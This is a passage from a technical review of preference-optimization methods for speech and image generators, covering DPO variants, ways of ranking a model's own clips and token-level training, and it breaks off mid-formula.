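Vu and colleagues tested whether other losses make better use of outside speech. They trained two models, GPT-SoVITS and the 300-million-parameter CosyVoice, on texts from LibriTTS. The preferred sample in each pair was either the LibriTTS recording or speech from Qwen3-TTS, a stronger model with 1.7 billion parameters. The dispreferred sample was the trained model's own output for the same text.

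The group compared four losses. DPO and WPO depend on the gap between the two implicit rewards, while APO-zero and NCA score each sample separately. The table shows WER on LibriTTS test sentences after two epochs at β = 0.1.

| Loss | CosyVoice, recordings | CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | GPT-SoVITS, recordings | GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.87% | 3.87% | 9.50% | 9.50% |
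| DPO | 4.59% | 3.27% | 18.12% | 7.54% |
| WPO | 4.81% | 3.22% | 13.03% | 7.59% |
| APO-zero | 3.73% | 3.32% | 11.78% | 6.73% |
| NCA | 3.76% | 3.62% | 9.71% | 7.20% |

For CosyVoice, recordings increased the word error rate (WER) under DPO and WPO but not under APO-zero or NCA. Reducing β to 0.01 made the difference much larger. WER rose to 29.78% with DPO and 25.57% with WPO, but stayed at 3.77% with APO-zero and 3.67% with NCA.

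The difference between the losses is consistent with likelihood displacement. At β = 0.1, DPO and WPO made every tested recording less probable, even though recordings were the preferred samples. APO-zero made 99.8% of them more probable, and NCA 96.0%. A loss that scores the preferred sample separately trains the policy to move towards the recording as well as away from its own speech.

The gains from recordings were small, however. APO-zero reduced CosyVoice's WER by 0.14 percentage points on LibriTTS, and each reported result comes from a single training run. The reduction was larger on SEED TTS Eval, a second set of English sentences, where WER fell from 4.27% to 3.70%.

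Changing the loss is not always enough. APO-zero raised GPT-SoVITS's WER from 9.50% to 11.78% on LibriTTS but lowered it from 4.27% to 3.83% on SEED TTS Eval, so testing on only one of these sets would have missed the mixed result.

### What is left after conversion to tokens

Training on Qwen3-TTS speech reduced word errors on LibriTTS for both models and all four losses. One likely reason is that training transferred more of that speech's advantage to the models.

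Preference training changes only the probabilities of CosyVoice's speech tokens, not the decoder that turns them into sound, so CosyVoice cannot learn any feature of a recording that the tokens do not capture.

To measure the loss, Vu and colleagues converted outside speech into CosyVoice's tokens and back into sound. The converted recordings lost most of their advantage in word errors. They scored 0.721 on speaker similarity and 4.349 on NISQA, compared with 0.709 and 4.357 for CosyVoice's own speech. By these measures, the preferred samples were hardly better than the dispreferred ones. Conversion raised the WER of Qwen3-TTS speech only from 2.7% to 2.9%, well below CosyVoice's 4.2%, and its speaker similarity was still higher than CosyVoice's, at 0.798.

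The Qwen3-TTS speech was also closer than the recordings to what the models would produce themselves. Before training, the average token log-probability under CosyVoice was −2.73 for recordings, −2.51 for its own speech and −2.26 for Qwen3-TTS speech. A typical token was therefore about 20% less probable in recordings than in CosyVoice's own speech, and about 30% more probable in Qwen3-TTS speech. For GPT-SoVITS, a typical token was 47% less probable in recordings than in the model's own speech, and 18% less probable in Qwen3-TTS speech. These figures fit the earlier finding that off-policy data brings smaller gains, though high probability does not prove that a model would generate such speech itself.

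The group weighted each pair by how probable the outside speech was relative to the model's own. The weight was highest when the outside speech's typical token was half as probable, and zero when the outside speech was at least as probable as the model's own. Many pairs therefore probably had no effect when CosyVoice was trained with Qwen3-TTS speech, which complicates the comparison. In a separate test, giving all pairs equal weight worked at least as well.

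Some measures also got worse. DPO with Qwen3-TTS speech raised CosyVoice's NISQA score from 4.484 to 4.542 but reduced its speaker similarity from 0.731 to 0.712, even though the Qwen3-TTS speech itself had higher similarity. On SEED TTS Eval, the same training cut CosyVoice's WER from 4.27% to 2.60% but raised GPT-SoVITS's WER from 4.27% to 4.46%.

A stronger model does not always give the better reading. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) treats the stronger model's speech as the preferred sample only if a check confirms that its rhythm, intonation and expression suit the text better than the weaker model's. Further filters apply minimum standards for predicted quality, word errors and speaker similarity, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reviews the remaining pairs. These checks take more work than labelling samples by their source, but they base the label on the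 speech itself.

### Bridge targets

Vu and colleagues also tried to make outside speech easier to learn from by combining it with the model's own. They adapted InCo-DPO, a method for text in which a stronger model begins an answer and the trained model finishes it. In the speech version, the preferred sample, which they call a bridge target, starts with part of the recording or Qwen3-TTS clip, and the trained model continues from there.

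Bridge training had two phases of one epoch each:

1. The preferred samples were bridge targets, and the dispreferred samples were the original model's own clips. For CosyVoice, the outside speech made up the first 60% of the tokens when it came from a recording and the first 80% when it came from Qwen3-TTS.
2. The preferred samples were complete recordings or Qwen3-TTS clips, and the dispreferred samples were new clips from the model after phase 1.

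With recordings, this raised CosyVoice's WER less than direct training did, but the WER was still higher than before training. With DPO, it was 4.26%, compared with 4.59% for direct training and 3.87% before training. With WPO, it was 4.18%, compared with 4.81% for direct training.

With Qwen3-TTS speech, bridge training did worse than direct training under DPO and WPO. Under DPO, the WER was 4.27% with bridge training and 3.27% with direct training. On a shared set of 1,000 sentences, the first phase of bridge training reduced the WER from 3.91% to 3.19%, but the second raised it to 4.23%. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is 0.68 to 1.50 percentage points. APO-zero and NCA kept their gains.

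In the second phase, the model's improved speech became the dispreferred sample, so training may have pushed the model away from what it had just learned. The experiment cannot isolate this cause, because the preferred samples also changed and the optimiser restarted. SpeechAlign also refreshed its dispreferred samples, but it kept improving for three rounds. Stopping after the first phase would have avoided the problem and given a WER close to the 3.30% that direct training achieved on the same sentences.

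The results for GPT-SoVITS with recordings need confirmation. Bridge training appears to undo all the damage from DPO on LibriTTS, bringing WER from 18.12% back to 9.50%. But all four bridge-trained models have the same reported speaker similarity and NISQA score on this test as the untrained model, to three decimal places. Their scores on SEED TTS Eval differ from the untrained model's and from one another, so the LibriTTS match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

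### Why likelihood did not predict quality

In the first experiment, CosyVoice trained on recordings, likelihood looked like a useful guide. The two losses that made recordings more probable reduced word errors, and the two that made them less probable increased word errors. The other experiments broke this pattern in both directions:

| Model, source and loss | Change in average token log-probability of the outside speech | WER on LibriTTS |
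|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings, DPO | −0.348 | 3.87% → 4.59% |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS, DPO | −0.318 | 3.87% → 3.27% |
| CosyVoice, recordings, APO-zero | +0.083 | 3.87% → 3.73% |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings, APO-zero | +0.138 | 9.50% → 11.78% |

The first two rows show nearly the same fall in probability but opposite effects on word errors. Distance from the original model, by a KL measure, didn't predict word errors any better. With Qwen3-TTS speech, direct DPO training changed CosyVoice's token probabilities more than bridge training did but led to fewer word errors.

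The two can diverge because the likelihood test measures the probability of one particular reading, while the model can read a sentence well in many other ways. A lower probability for one good reading does no harm if other good readings replace it, and the model can still make mistakes in its own readings when that probability rises.

### Pairs in which both samples are recordings

If both samples are recordings, a model cannot tell them apart by origin. *Emo-DPO* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built such pairs from the Emotional Speech Database (ESD), in which ten English speakers read the same 350 sentences in five emotional styles. When the prompt specified happy speech, the happy recording was preferred and a recording of the same sentence in another emotion was dispreferred. The happy recording could also be the dispreferred sample when the prompt specified anger. Always favouring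 one kind of recording would not satisfy both prompts, so the model has to use the requested emotion.

Applied to these pairs, the derivation used for SpeechAlign gives a DPO reward equal to the log of how many times more common a reading is in the requested emotion than in the others. If the requested emotion is happiness, a clearly happy reading gets a high reward, while one that would suit several emotions equally gets a reward near zero. Training with a small β should therefore exaggerate the emotion.

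Gao and colleagues started from CosyVoice and added two supervised terms to the DPO loss. Removing the DPO term raised the WER from 4.54% to 4.94% and made the rhythm and intonation less like real speech, but did not change emotional similarity to the real recordings. Removing one of the supervised terms as well brought the WER back to 4.52%, so DPO's benefit to intelligibility is uncertain. Listeners preferred the full method to CosyVoice in 88.7% of comparisons, though this test also included the effect of fine-tuning on emotional speech.

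In *Conversation Context-aware Direct Preference Optimization for Style-Controlled Speech Synthesis*, Kojima, Fujita and colleagues (2025) paired speech whose emotion fit a conversation with speech whose emotion did not, generating both with a speech model that could follow emotion labels. After training on 300 pairs, average emotion recognition accuracy rose from 48% to 67%. However, the published breakdown covers only 43 clips, and the classifier recognised the emotion in 22 of them before training and 29 after. Listeners found the speech about equally natural before and after training.

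In *Emo-BPO*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2026) used recordings in different emotions but not the DPO loss. They trained one copy of a diffusion model's denoising network on the requested emotion and another on a competing emotion, then pushed generation towards the first and away from the second. This closely resembles the cPGD method for images. Removing the second copy lowered emotional similarity to real speech from 99.2 to 97.4 and raised the WER from 3.8% to 4.5%, so the contrast helped even without a preference loss.

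Preference pairs can still do harm when both samples come from the same source. In *Emo-LiPO*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took every sample from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts, with three levels of intensity for each emotion. They started from CosyVoice, which had a WER of 4.47%, and compared several ways to arrange the samples.

| Training data | WER | Emotion recognised |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice baseline | 4.47% | 29.9% |
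| Randomly chosen pairs | 12.78% | 33.5% |
| Pairs with different emotions, same intensity | 4.78% | 34.9% |
| Pairs with the same emotion, different intensities | 6.79% | 37.2% |
| Ranked lists | 4.26% | 39.5% |

Each list contained the requested reading, the same emotion at the other two intensities, a neutral reading and one in another emotion. The loss compares all samples in a list and gives more weight to pairs that are further apart in the ranking. The ranked lists gave the fewest word errors and the highest emotion recognition scores. The large difference between random and structured pairs shows that results depend on how the two samples in a pair differ, even when both come from the same stronger model.

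### Real images against generated ones

Image researchers have had more success with real data as the preferred side. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, took the idea from generative adversarial networks, which train a second network, the discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones. Direct Discriminative Optimization (DDO) needs no second network because it uses the policy's own probabilities as the discriminator, much as DPO uses them as a reward model. Writing $\hat r_\theta(y)$ for the implicit reward, the loss is

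$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_\theta(y))\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \sigma(-\hat r_\theta(y))\big]$$

The first term makes real images more probable than they were under the reference policy, and the second makes generated images less probable. The images do not have to be paired. If α and β are 1 and the model is flexible enough, the optimal policy matches the distribution of real images. With a smaller β, the optimal policy overshoots that distribution, by the same formula as in SPIN.

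Like APO-zero and NCA, DDO scores real and generated samples separately. The two policies used to illustrate likelihood displacement have the same DPO loss, but one raises the preferred output's probability from 0.10 to 0.20 and the other lowers it to 0.04. With α and β at 1, the DDO loss falls from 1.386 to 0.811 for the first policy and only to 1.348 for the second. This protection against likelihood displacement weakens as α grows. At α = 10, the second policy has the lower loss, and Zheng and colleagues typically used α values between 0.5 and 50. Separate scoring alone therefore does not explain their success.

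Their main measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike.

| Model and image set | FID before DDO | FID after DDO |
|---|---|---|
| EDM, CIFAR-10 with class labels | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| EDM2-S, ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| EDM2-L, ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels | 1.96 | 1.26 |
| VAR-d30, ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels | 4.74 | 1.79 |

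The first three are diffusion models, and VAR-d30 generates images as tokens. None of the results in the table use guidance. More training with the original diffusion loss did not improve the CIFAR-10 model. SpeechAlign similarly found that the contrast mattered more than extra training on real data.

This work is a poor guide to speech for two reasons. First, FID rewards similarity to real images, which is also what the loss optimises, whereas WER and speaker similarity measure only some of the ways speech can resemble a recording. Second, the training stopped before it could do much damage. Zheng and colleagues found that the loss was useful early on but did not bring the model all the way to the data distribution, so they trained in short rounds, using the best model from each as the next reference policy.

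Other papers have used real data in similar ways. *RealDPO* (2025) pairs each real video with three videos generated from the same caption. In *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), human annotators compared generated images with a reference image where one existed, and could choose either a generated image or the reference as the preferred sample. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the DDO loss to text.

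### Recordings outside the pairs

Recordings can also stabilise training without being preferred samples. *EmpDPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) taught a diffusion speech model to stress chosen words. The model generated five clips of each sentence, and an automatic detector helped to pick the ones with the best and worst emphasis. The final dataset had 5,171 pairs in six languages.

With the preference loss alone, the model's denoising errors on both samples in each pair rose sharply after about 2,000 steps, and its speech became unintelligible. The group therefore added the ordinary diffusion loss on other speech, which they call replay, and compared real recordings with the preferred clips from the pairs as the source.

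| Training | Emphasis gain | Loudness | NISQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.069 | −19.7 | 4.42 |
| DPO with replay of preferred clips | 0.136 | −14.0 | 3.74 |
| DPO with replay of recordings | 0.136 | −19.6 | 4.34 |

Both versions doubled the detector's measure of emphasis, but the one that replayed the model's own clips also made all the speech 5.7 decibels louder and lowered its predicted quality. Recordings prevented both side effects. In a test with 364 listeners, the version with recordings raised the average rating for emphasis from 3.15 to 3.56 out of 5, with little change in naturalness.

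In this design, the model learns what to change from ranked clips, while recordings keep the rest of its speech normal. The recordings are not part of the ranked pairs, so they cannot make the pairs easier to separate.

### Comparing the options

The next table gives one favourable and one unfavourable result for each option. These are examples rather than the extremes, and they come from different models and tests, so they do not rank the options.

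| Data | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Model's best clip over its worst | Koel-TTS: CER 1.92% → 0.67% | CosyVoice2: combined error 31.32% after a second epoch |
| Recording over model's clip, with DPO | SpeechAlign: WER 7.2% → 6.0% | CosyVoice2: combined error 3.47% → 93.42% |
| Recording over model's clip, with APO-zero or NCA | CosyVoice: WER 3.87% → 3.73% | GPT-SoVITS: WER 9.50% → 11.78% |
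| Stronger model's clip over model's clip | CosyVoice: WER 3.87% → 3.22% | GPT-SoVITS: WER 4.27% → 4.77% on SEED TTS Eval |
| Bridge targets, then complete outside speech | CosyVoice: WER 3.87% → 3.38% with Qwen3-TTS speech and APO-zero | CosyVoice: WER 3.87% → 4.29% with Qwen3-TTS speech and WPO |
| Recording with the right emotion over one with the wrong emotion | Emo-DPO: WER 4.94% → 4.54% when the DPO term is added | No gain in emotional similarity from the DPO term |
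| Ranked clips, plus recordings in a supervised term | Emphasis gain doubled with little loss of quality | Speech enhancement without echo: speaker similarity 0.691 → 0.666 |

Ranked clips have the strongest support, since five groups found they worked better than recordings. They are the sensible default when a model sometimes produces what the developer wants and an automatic measure can detect it. A supervised term on recordings is an easy safeguard to add for longer runs.

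Speech from a stronger model is worth trying when even the best of the model's own clips are poor. The evidence comes mainly from Vu and colleagues, who did not compare it with ranked clips, so it is unclear which would have helped CosyVoice more. Before training, a developer can convert the outside speech into the model's tokens and back, then score the result against the model's own clips. If the converted speech scores no better, the model would probably learn little from the pairs.

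APO-zero or NCA is a safer choice than DPO for recordings, although the gains so far are small. Pairs of recordings are useful for qualities such as emotion, when a corpus contains the same sentence spoken in several ways. They do little to reduce skipped or repeated words, because careful human readers seldom make those mistakes.

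## How to rank a model's own speech, 2025 to 2026

A model's own clips come without labels, so developers who build preference pairs from them need a way to rank them. Most speech groups use an automatic measure such as word error rate (WER). DPO then trains the model to produce whatever scores well on that measure, even where the score is wrong. Researchers have tried ranking clips with speech recognisers, quality predictors, learned judges and text language models, and some have labelled only the part of a clip that went wrong instead of the whole clip.

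### A metric in place of a reward model

To build a pair with a metric $m$, a developer typically samples $N$ clips for one input and keeps the best and the worst:

$$y_w = \arg\max_{y_i} m(x, y_i), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_{y_i} m(x, y_i)$$

All the preference information in the pair comes from the metric $m$. When DPO fits its implicit reward to such pairs, it learns how $m$ ranks clips, just as it would learn human labellers' rankings. The metric therefore acts as an external reward. It is usually a neural network, such as a speech recogniser or a predictor trained on listeners' ratings. Although it is not trained on the preference pairs, its errors become errors in the labels.

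DPO trains only on which clip in a pair scored higher, whereas reinforcement learning with PPO uses the metric's actual scores. A clip with one wrong word and a clip with ten therefore count equally as losers, unless the developer filters pairs by the size of the gap. In a single round of DPO, the metric also scores only clips from the starting model, so training does not keep testing the metric on new kinds of output.

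A fixed metric always ranks the same two clips the same way, so its labels have the unanimity problem that Azar and colleagues described. This makes the length of training especially important.

### Recogniser errors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built INTP, a dataset of about 250,000 pairs, in *Advancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Intelligibility across Diverse Domains via Preference Alignment*. The clips came from three models: ARS (autoregressive), F5-TTS (flow-matching) and MaskGCT (masked). Many of the texts contained things that text-to-speech models often misread, such as repeated words or a mixture of English and Chinese.

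Some pairs matched a model's clip with the lowest word error rate (WER) with its clip with the highest, excluding pairs where the gap was too small. Others compared clips from different models, because even a weak model sometimes gives the best reading. In 10,000 such comparisons, ARS won about a quarter of those against the stronger CosyVoice 2.

The group also produced bad clips on purpose, much as Tango 2 did with wrong captions. For example, they changed "A panda eats shoots and leaves" to "A pan duh eights shots n leafs" and used the resulting speech as the dispreferred sample for the original sentence. In other cases they moved the punctuation, which altered the pauses.

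To check the WER ranking, listeners judged whether the clips in 300 same-model pairs matched their texts. For F5-TTS, they accepted 88% of the preferred clips and 16% of the dispreferred ones. For CosyVoice 2, they accepted all the preferred clips but also 75% of the dispreferred ones. WER therefore becomes a less useful label as models improve, because more of the dispreferred clips are correct readings that the recogniser transcribed wrongly.

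The next table shows the effect of DPO on INTP. WER is an average over ordinary, hard-to-pronounce, mixed-language and cross-lingual tests. In cross-lingual tests, the voice sample and the text are in different languages. Listeners compared naturalness on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive values favour the trained model.

| Model | WER | Clips that listeners judged accurate | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
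| ARS | 24.5% → 15.4% | 71.0% → 89.0% | +0.64 |
| F5-TTS | 17.8% → 9.6% | 69.2% → 84.8% | +0.44 |
| MaskGCT | 14.0% → 9.7% | 87.1% → 93.5% | +0.32 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 13.1% → 10.6% | 82.5% → 93.0% | +0.33 |
| Ints | 12.0% → 8.0% | 88.8% → 93.7% | +0.17 |

All three model types improved, and the listeners' judgements show that the gains were more than a better fit to the recogniser. None of the pairs came from CosyVoice 2 or Ints, both autoregressive, so speech from weaker models helped stronger ones. Most of the gain came on difficult texts; on ordinary sentences, CosyVoice 2's WER fell only from 2.09% to 1.65%.

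F5-TTS became slightly worse at matching voices. Its speaker similarity fell from 0.615 to 0.591, and listeners preferred the original model's voice match in 24% of comparisons and the trained model's in 10%.

In further tests on ARS, SFT on the preferred clips for ordinary texts reduced the average WER from 24.5% to 22.3%, while DPO on pairs containing the same clips reduced it to 16.8%. The source of the pairs made little difference. The WER was 16.9% with pairs from ARS, 16.4% with MaskGCT's and 16.6% with F5-TTS's. In speech restoration, by contrast, each model had improved most when trained on its own type of pair. The source may have mattered less for the three INTP models because they were all trained on the same speech corpus, Emilia.

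The type of text mattered more for particular weaknesses. On tongue twisters and repeated words, pairs with ordinary texts reduced ARS's WER from 20.0% to 17.4%, while pairs with repeated words reduced it to 12.9%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a second round on Ints with new pairs from the trained model, but its average WER fell only from 8.0% to 7.1%.

*JoyVoice* (2025), a report on a speech model from the Chinese company JD.com, uses a simpler rule. Every clip without character errors is preferred to every clip of the same text that has at least one. If $k$ of a text's $N$ clips are error-free, this gives $k(N-k)$ pairs. With ten clips, a text yields 25 pairs if five are error-free, 9 if nine are and none if all are. Texts that the model reads correctly about half the time therefore have the most influence.

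The published results cover a two-stage version of JoyVoice. After DPO, the character error rate fell from 1.13% to 0.73% on ordinary Chinese sentences and from 6.07% to 5.56% on a harder Chinese set. The word error rate on English sentences fell from 1.75% to 1.45%. Speaker similarity rose slightly on all three sets. But human recordings score 1.26% on the ordinary Chinese set and 2.14% on the English one, so the model's error rates on both were already lower than the human ones before DPO. A further fall may mean only that the speech is easier for the recogniser to transcribe.

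Ranking by recogniser errors also works for sounds other than words if the recogniser can transcribe them, as in the CosyVoice2 experiments with laughter and sighs.

### One set of clips, three rankings

In *Breaking the Quality-Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared different rankings of the same candidate clips. Target speaker extraction isolates one person's voice from a recording of several people talking. Their model processes live audio in 560-millisecond chunks.

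The model generated 16 versions of the target voice for each mixture. The group ranked these separately by DNSMOS, by WER and by similarity to a clean reference recording of the target speaker. They measured similarity with WavLM, a network trained on large amounts of natural speech, whose embeddings encode both the sounds and the speaker. For each ranking, they paired the best version with the worst and tried five values of β, saving the model at three points in each run. The table shows the setting they highlighted for each ranking.

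| Ranking | DNSMOS overall | WER | WavLM similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.121 | 12.9% | 0.961 |
| DNSMOS | 3.257 | 16.1% | 0.953 |
| WER | 3.110 | 13.1% | 0.966 |
| WavLM similarity | 3.122 | 12.3% | 0.965 |

Ranking by DNSMOS led to reward hacking. Predicted quality rose in all 15 settings, but so did word errors. In a published example, the trained model weakened the low frequencies and erased some consonants. Peng and colleagues suggest that DNSMOS treats such sounds as distortion and gives smoother speech a higher score.

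Longer training made the problem worse. At β = 0.9, the WER reached 31.6% by the last checkpoint. At β = 0.3, it reached 81.3%, and the DNSMOS score fell to 1.42. This second result looks more like the general collapse seen in other long DPO runs. Reward hacking alone cannot explain it, because the model no longer scored well even on DNSMOS, the measure used to rank its pairs.

Only the WavLM ranking improved intelligibility without lowering overall quality. The group describes this as a gain in both, but quality rose by only 0.001 points. The background score rose from 3.752 to 3.837, while the speech signal score fell from 3.541 to 3.491. The gain in intelligibility also depended on the settings. Of the 15 tried, one clearly beat the starting WER, two roughly matched it and 12 were worse. The paper's headline 10.9% reduction includes the effect of an earlier change to the network, and DPO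 accounts for a 4.7% reduction. The evidence against ranking by DNSMOS alone is therefore much stronger than the evidence for ranking by WavLM.

Ranking by WER did not improve WER in any setting, although it did in INTP and JoyVoice. The reason may be that the gaps in WER between versions were small. The WER of a ten-word sentence moves in steps of ten percentage points, so many of the 16 versions probably tied or differed by a single word. INTP excluded pairs with small gaps, but Peng and colleagues describe no such filter.

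The WavLM ranking uses the clean recording to help choose between two of the model's own outputs, rather than as the preferred sample. Both samples come from the model, so it cannot separate them by origin. Requiring several measures to agree, as in the four-metric rule for the GenSR-Pref restoration pairs, also guards against hacking.

### Listeners and learned judges

Each of these metrics covers only part of what people hear. A judge model can instead compare two clips and choose the better one overall. *SpeechJudge* provides 99,000 pairs of clips with human labels for intelligibility and naturalness, along with a benchmark and a reward model for naturalness.

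In *UniSRM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter audio language model to judge speech clips. It rates each clip from 0 to 10 for accuracy of the text, speaker similarity, expressiveness and naturalness, explains the ratings, and then chooses a winner. The model first learned to imitate judgements by Google's Gemini. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing the right winner and for ranking the clips correctly on each aspect.

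The next table shows how often each judge agreed with listeners on 498 pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Speaker similarity | 48.0% |
| DNSMOS | 49.8% |
| UTMOS | 50.2% |
| SpeechJudge | 57.2% |
| WER | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 61.0% |
| UniSRM | 65.1% |

Even the best judge disagreed with listeners on about a third of the pairs, and two popular quality predictors did no better than chance. The pairs came from several speech systems and sometimes included a real recording, so the predictors might do better at ranking clips from a single model. SpeechJudge was also at a disadvantage because it focuses on naturalness, while the labels record overall preference.

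UniSRM's own result is probably too favourable. UniSRM was trained on Gemini's labels, and Wang and colleagues kept a test pair only if Gemini's label matched the majority of three listeners. With 498 pairs, each figure also has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the order of the top few judges is uncertain.

Learned judges are slower than metrics but cheaper than human listeners. UniSRM takes about nine seconds per step. If each step judges one pair, labelling a dataset the size of INTP would take one GPU about 26 days. Wang and colleagues paid listeners about 1.05 yuan per comparison, so three human judgements per pair would cost about 790,000 yuan for the same dataset.

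Human judgements are noisy too, and can change with how people receive the material. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, asked 94 people to rate two chatbot answers to a series of prompts. Some read the answers and others heard them in a synthetic voice. The group measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that raters' scores are perfectly consistent. If one rater has a reliability of $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

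$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For spoken answers, $\rho$ was 0.31, and the formula gives 0.57 for three raters and 0.80 for nine. For written answers, $\rho$ was 0.24, and the formula gives 0.74 for nine raters.

Even with about nine raters per answer, listeners and readers favoured the same answer for only 53 of 100 prompts, which is close to chance. They agreed more often when the ratings were further apart, so some of the disagreement came from answers with similar ratings. Listeners rewarded length less than readers did. They also chose a winner at smaller differences, averaging 28 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 42 for readers.

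Broukhim and colleagues compared different answers spoken in the same voice. They did not compare different readings of the same text, so their results matter most for spoken assistants, whose developers often convert text preference data into speech and assume that the labels still hold.

### Ranking by meaning

Some speech models continue a spoken passage without using text. Their continuations often repeat phrases or become incoherent, and measures of sound quality do not detect these faults. *Align-SLM* used a speech recogniser to transcribe several continuations of each passage, then ranked the transcripts. Each score required a decoder, a recogniser and a language model, which was too slow to repeat throughout training, so *Align-SLM* scored the continuations in advance and used DPO.

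Researchers tested two rankings on the 1.3-billion-parameter model TWIST. In the first, the preferred continuation was the one whose transcript had the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. In the second, the text model Mistral 7B rated each continuation from 1 to 5 for likelihood and meaning. Continuations rated 3 or higher could be preferred samples, and those rated 1 were dispreferred. Both rankings excluded very repetitive continuations from the preferred samples.

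In the story test below, the model must give a story's real ending a higher probability than a random one. GPT-4o rated the continuations from 1 to 5.

| Training | Perplexity | Correct story endings | GPT-4o rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 114.9 | 69.7% | 1.82 |
| More training on next-token prediction | 116.3 | 70.7% | 1.83 |
| DPO, ranked by perplexity | 52.1 | 67.7% | 1.85 |
| DPO, ranked by Mistral | 100.5 | 74.2% | 2.06 |

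Ranking by perplexity more than halved the perplexity and improved grammar, but made the model worse at recognising the right ending to a story. Perplexity therefore captured part of good language but not whether a continuation made sense. Ranking by Mistral's ratings led to better results on the story test and higher ratings from GPT-4o, which was not used to choose the pairs.

The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 75.4% to 83.8% on the story test. With more data and a second round that used stricter thresholds, it reached 86.8%. Predicted audio quality stayed about the same for the smaller model and rose for the larger one. However, this ranking cannot teach tone or emotion, because transcripts don't contain them.

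### Giving credit to the faulty part

All these rankings apply to whole clips, although often only a word or two goes wrong. At 50 tokens a second, a half-second mistake in a ten-second clip takes up 25 of the 500 tokens, but ordinary DPO also lowers the probability of the other 475.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech*, restricted the training signal to the faulty part of a clip. Their method, FPO, first ranks clips by a combined score for intelligibility, quality, speaker similarity and duration. Speech recognisers and silence detectors find most of the faults, and people help mark unnatural pauses. For a mispronunciation or an odd silence, the loss includes only the affected tokens. For a repetition or a cut-off sentence, it includes every token from the start of the error onward, because such errors usually disrupt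 the rest of the clip.

The loss printed in the paper does not fully match this description. It uses the probabilities of whole clips inside the sigmoid and sums the result over the marked tokens, which would only give more weight to pairs with longer faults. The experiments may have used a different calculation.

The group trained CosyVoice on different numbers of pairs and compared FPO with DPO on whole clips. A bad case is a clip with a WER above 20% or a UTMOS score below 3.

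| Training | Mandarin CER | English WER | Bad cases, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.26% | 6.97% | 31% |
| DPO, 1,000 pairs | 7.76% | 6.54% | 17% |
| FPO, 1,000 pairs | 3.92% | 3.15% | 8% |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 4.14% | 3.85% | 9% |
| FPO, 5,000 pairs | 3.11% | 2.56% | 3% |

FPO with 1,000 pairs did slightly better than DPO with 5,000. Listeners preferred FPO's speech in 44% of comparisons and DPO's in 29%. But marking faults takes more work than ranking clips, so fewer pairs do not necessarily mean less effort.

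Finer labels may not explain the whole difference. UNO, which labels whole clips, reduced the Mandarin CER to 5.36%, much further than DPO did with the same amount of data. UNO also scored higher than FPO on speaker similarity and UTMOS. Yao and colleagues accept FPO's lower scores as a trade-off, since it targets local faults rather than the overall voice.

Kotoge and Sasaki (2025), in *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech*, found the important tokens without marking them by hand. They studied the Japanese word 辛い, which is pronounced *karai* when it means spicy and *tsurai* when it means hard to bear, so a model has to infer the reading from the rest of the sentence.

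Their method, TKTO, builds on KTO, which learns from separate good and bad clips instead of pairs. They trained one copy of the model with the correct labels, $\pi^+$, and another with the labels swapped, $\pi^-$. The two copies differ most on tokens that distinguish good clips from bad ones. Let $d_t$ be a token's log-probability under $\pi^+$ minus its log-probability under $\pi^-$, limited to between −2 and 2. The token then receives the weight

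$$w_t = e^{\mu d_t}$$

where $\mu$ is 1 for good clips and −1 for bad ones. In bad clips, the average difference for the tokens of 辛い was −1.54, which corresponds to a weight of about 4.7. A token on which the copies agree has a weight of 1. A final round of training applies KTO to each token with these weights.

The next table shows results for the female voice.

| Training | Correct reading of 辛い | CER |
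|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.3% | 12.8% |
| DPO, pairs | 70.6% | 12.0% |
| KTO, pairs | 65.4% | 6.6% |
| TKTO, pairs | 68.1% | 5.9% |
| KTO, separate clips | 93.3% | 7.9% |
| TKTO, separate clips | 94.9% | 7.5% |

Most of the gain in correct readings came from the data rather than the token weights. A text can supply a pair only if the model reads it correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, so the group had just 1,500 pairs but 9,000 separate clips. KTO, which doesn't need pairs, reached 93.3% without token weights, and the weights added 1.6 percentage points. The paper's headline gains of 39% in accuracy and 54% in CER come from different versions, one trained on separate clips and the other on pairs. Every sentence in the dataset contained the same ambiguous word, so it is unclear how well the method would work on other words.

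### Keeping the model's place in the text

When a speech model skips or repeats words, it has often lost its place in the text. *AlignDPO* (Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem directly. Attention heads in a transformer determine which parts of the input influence each new token. In the paper's 530-million-parameter speech model, three heads tracked the text from left to right as the model spoke it.

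They scored this tracking with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method from speech recognition. If $A_{t,j}$ is the attention that speech token $t$ gives to text unit $j$, and the text has $L$ units, the score is

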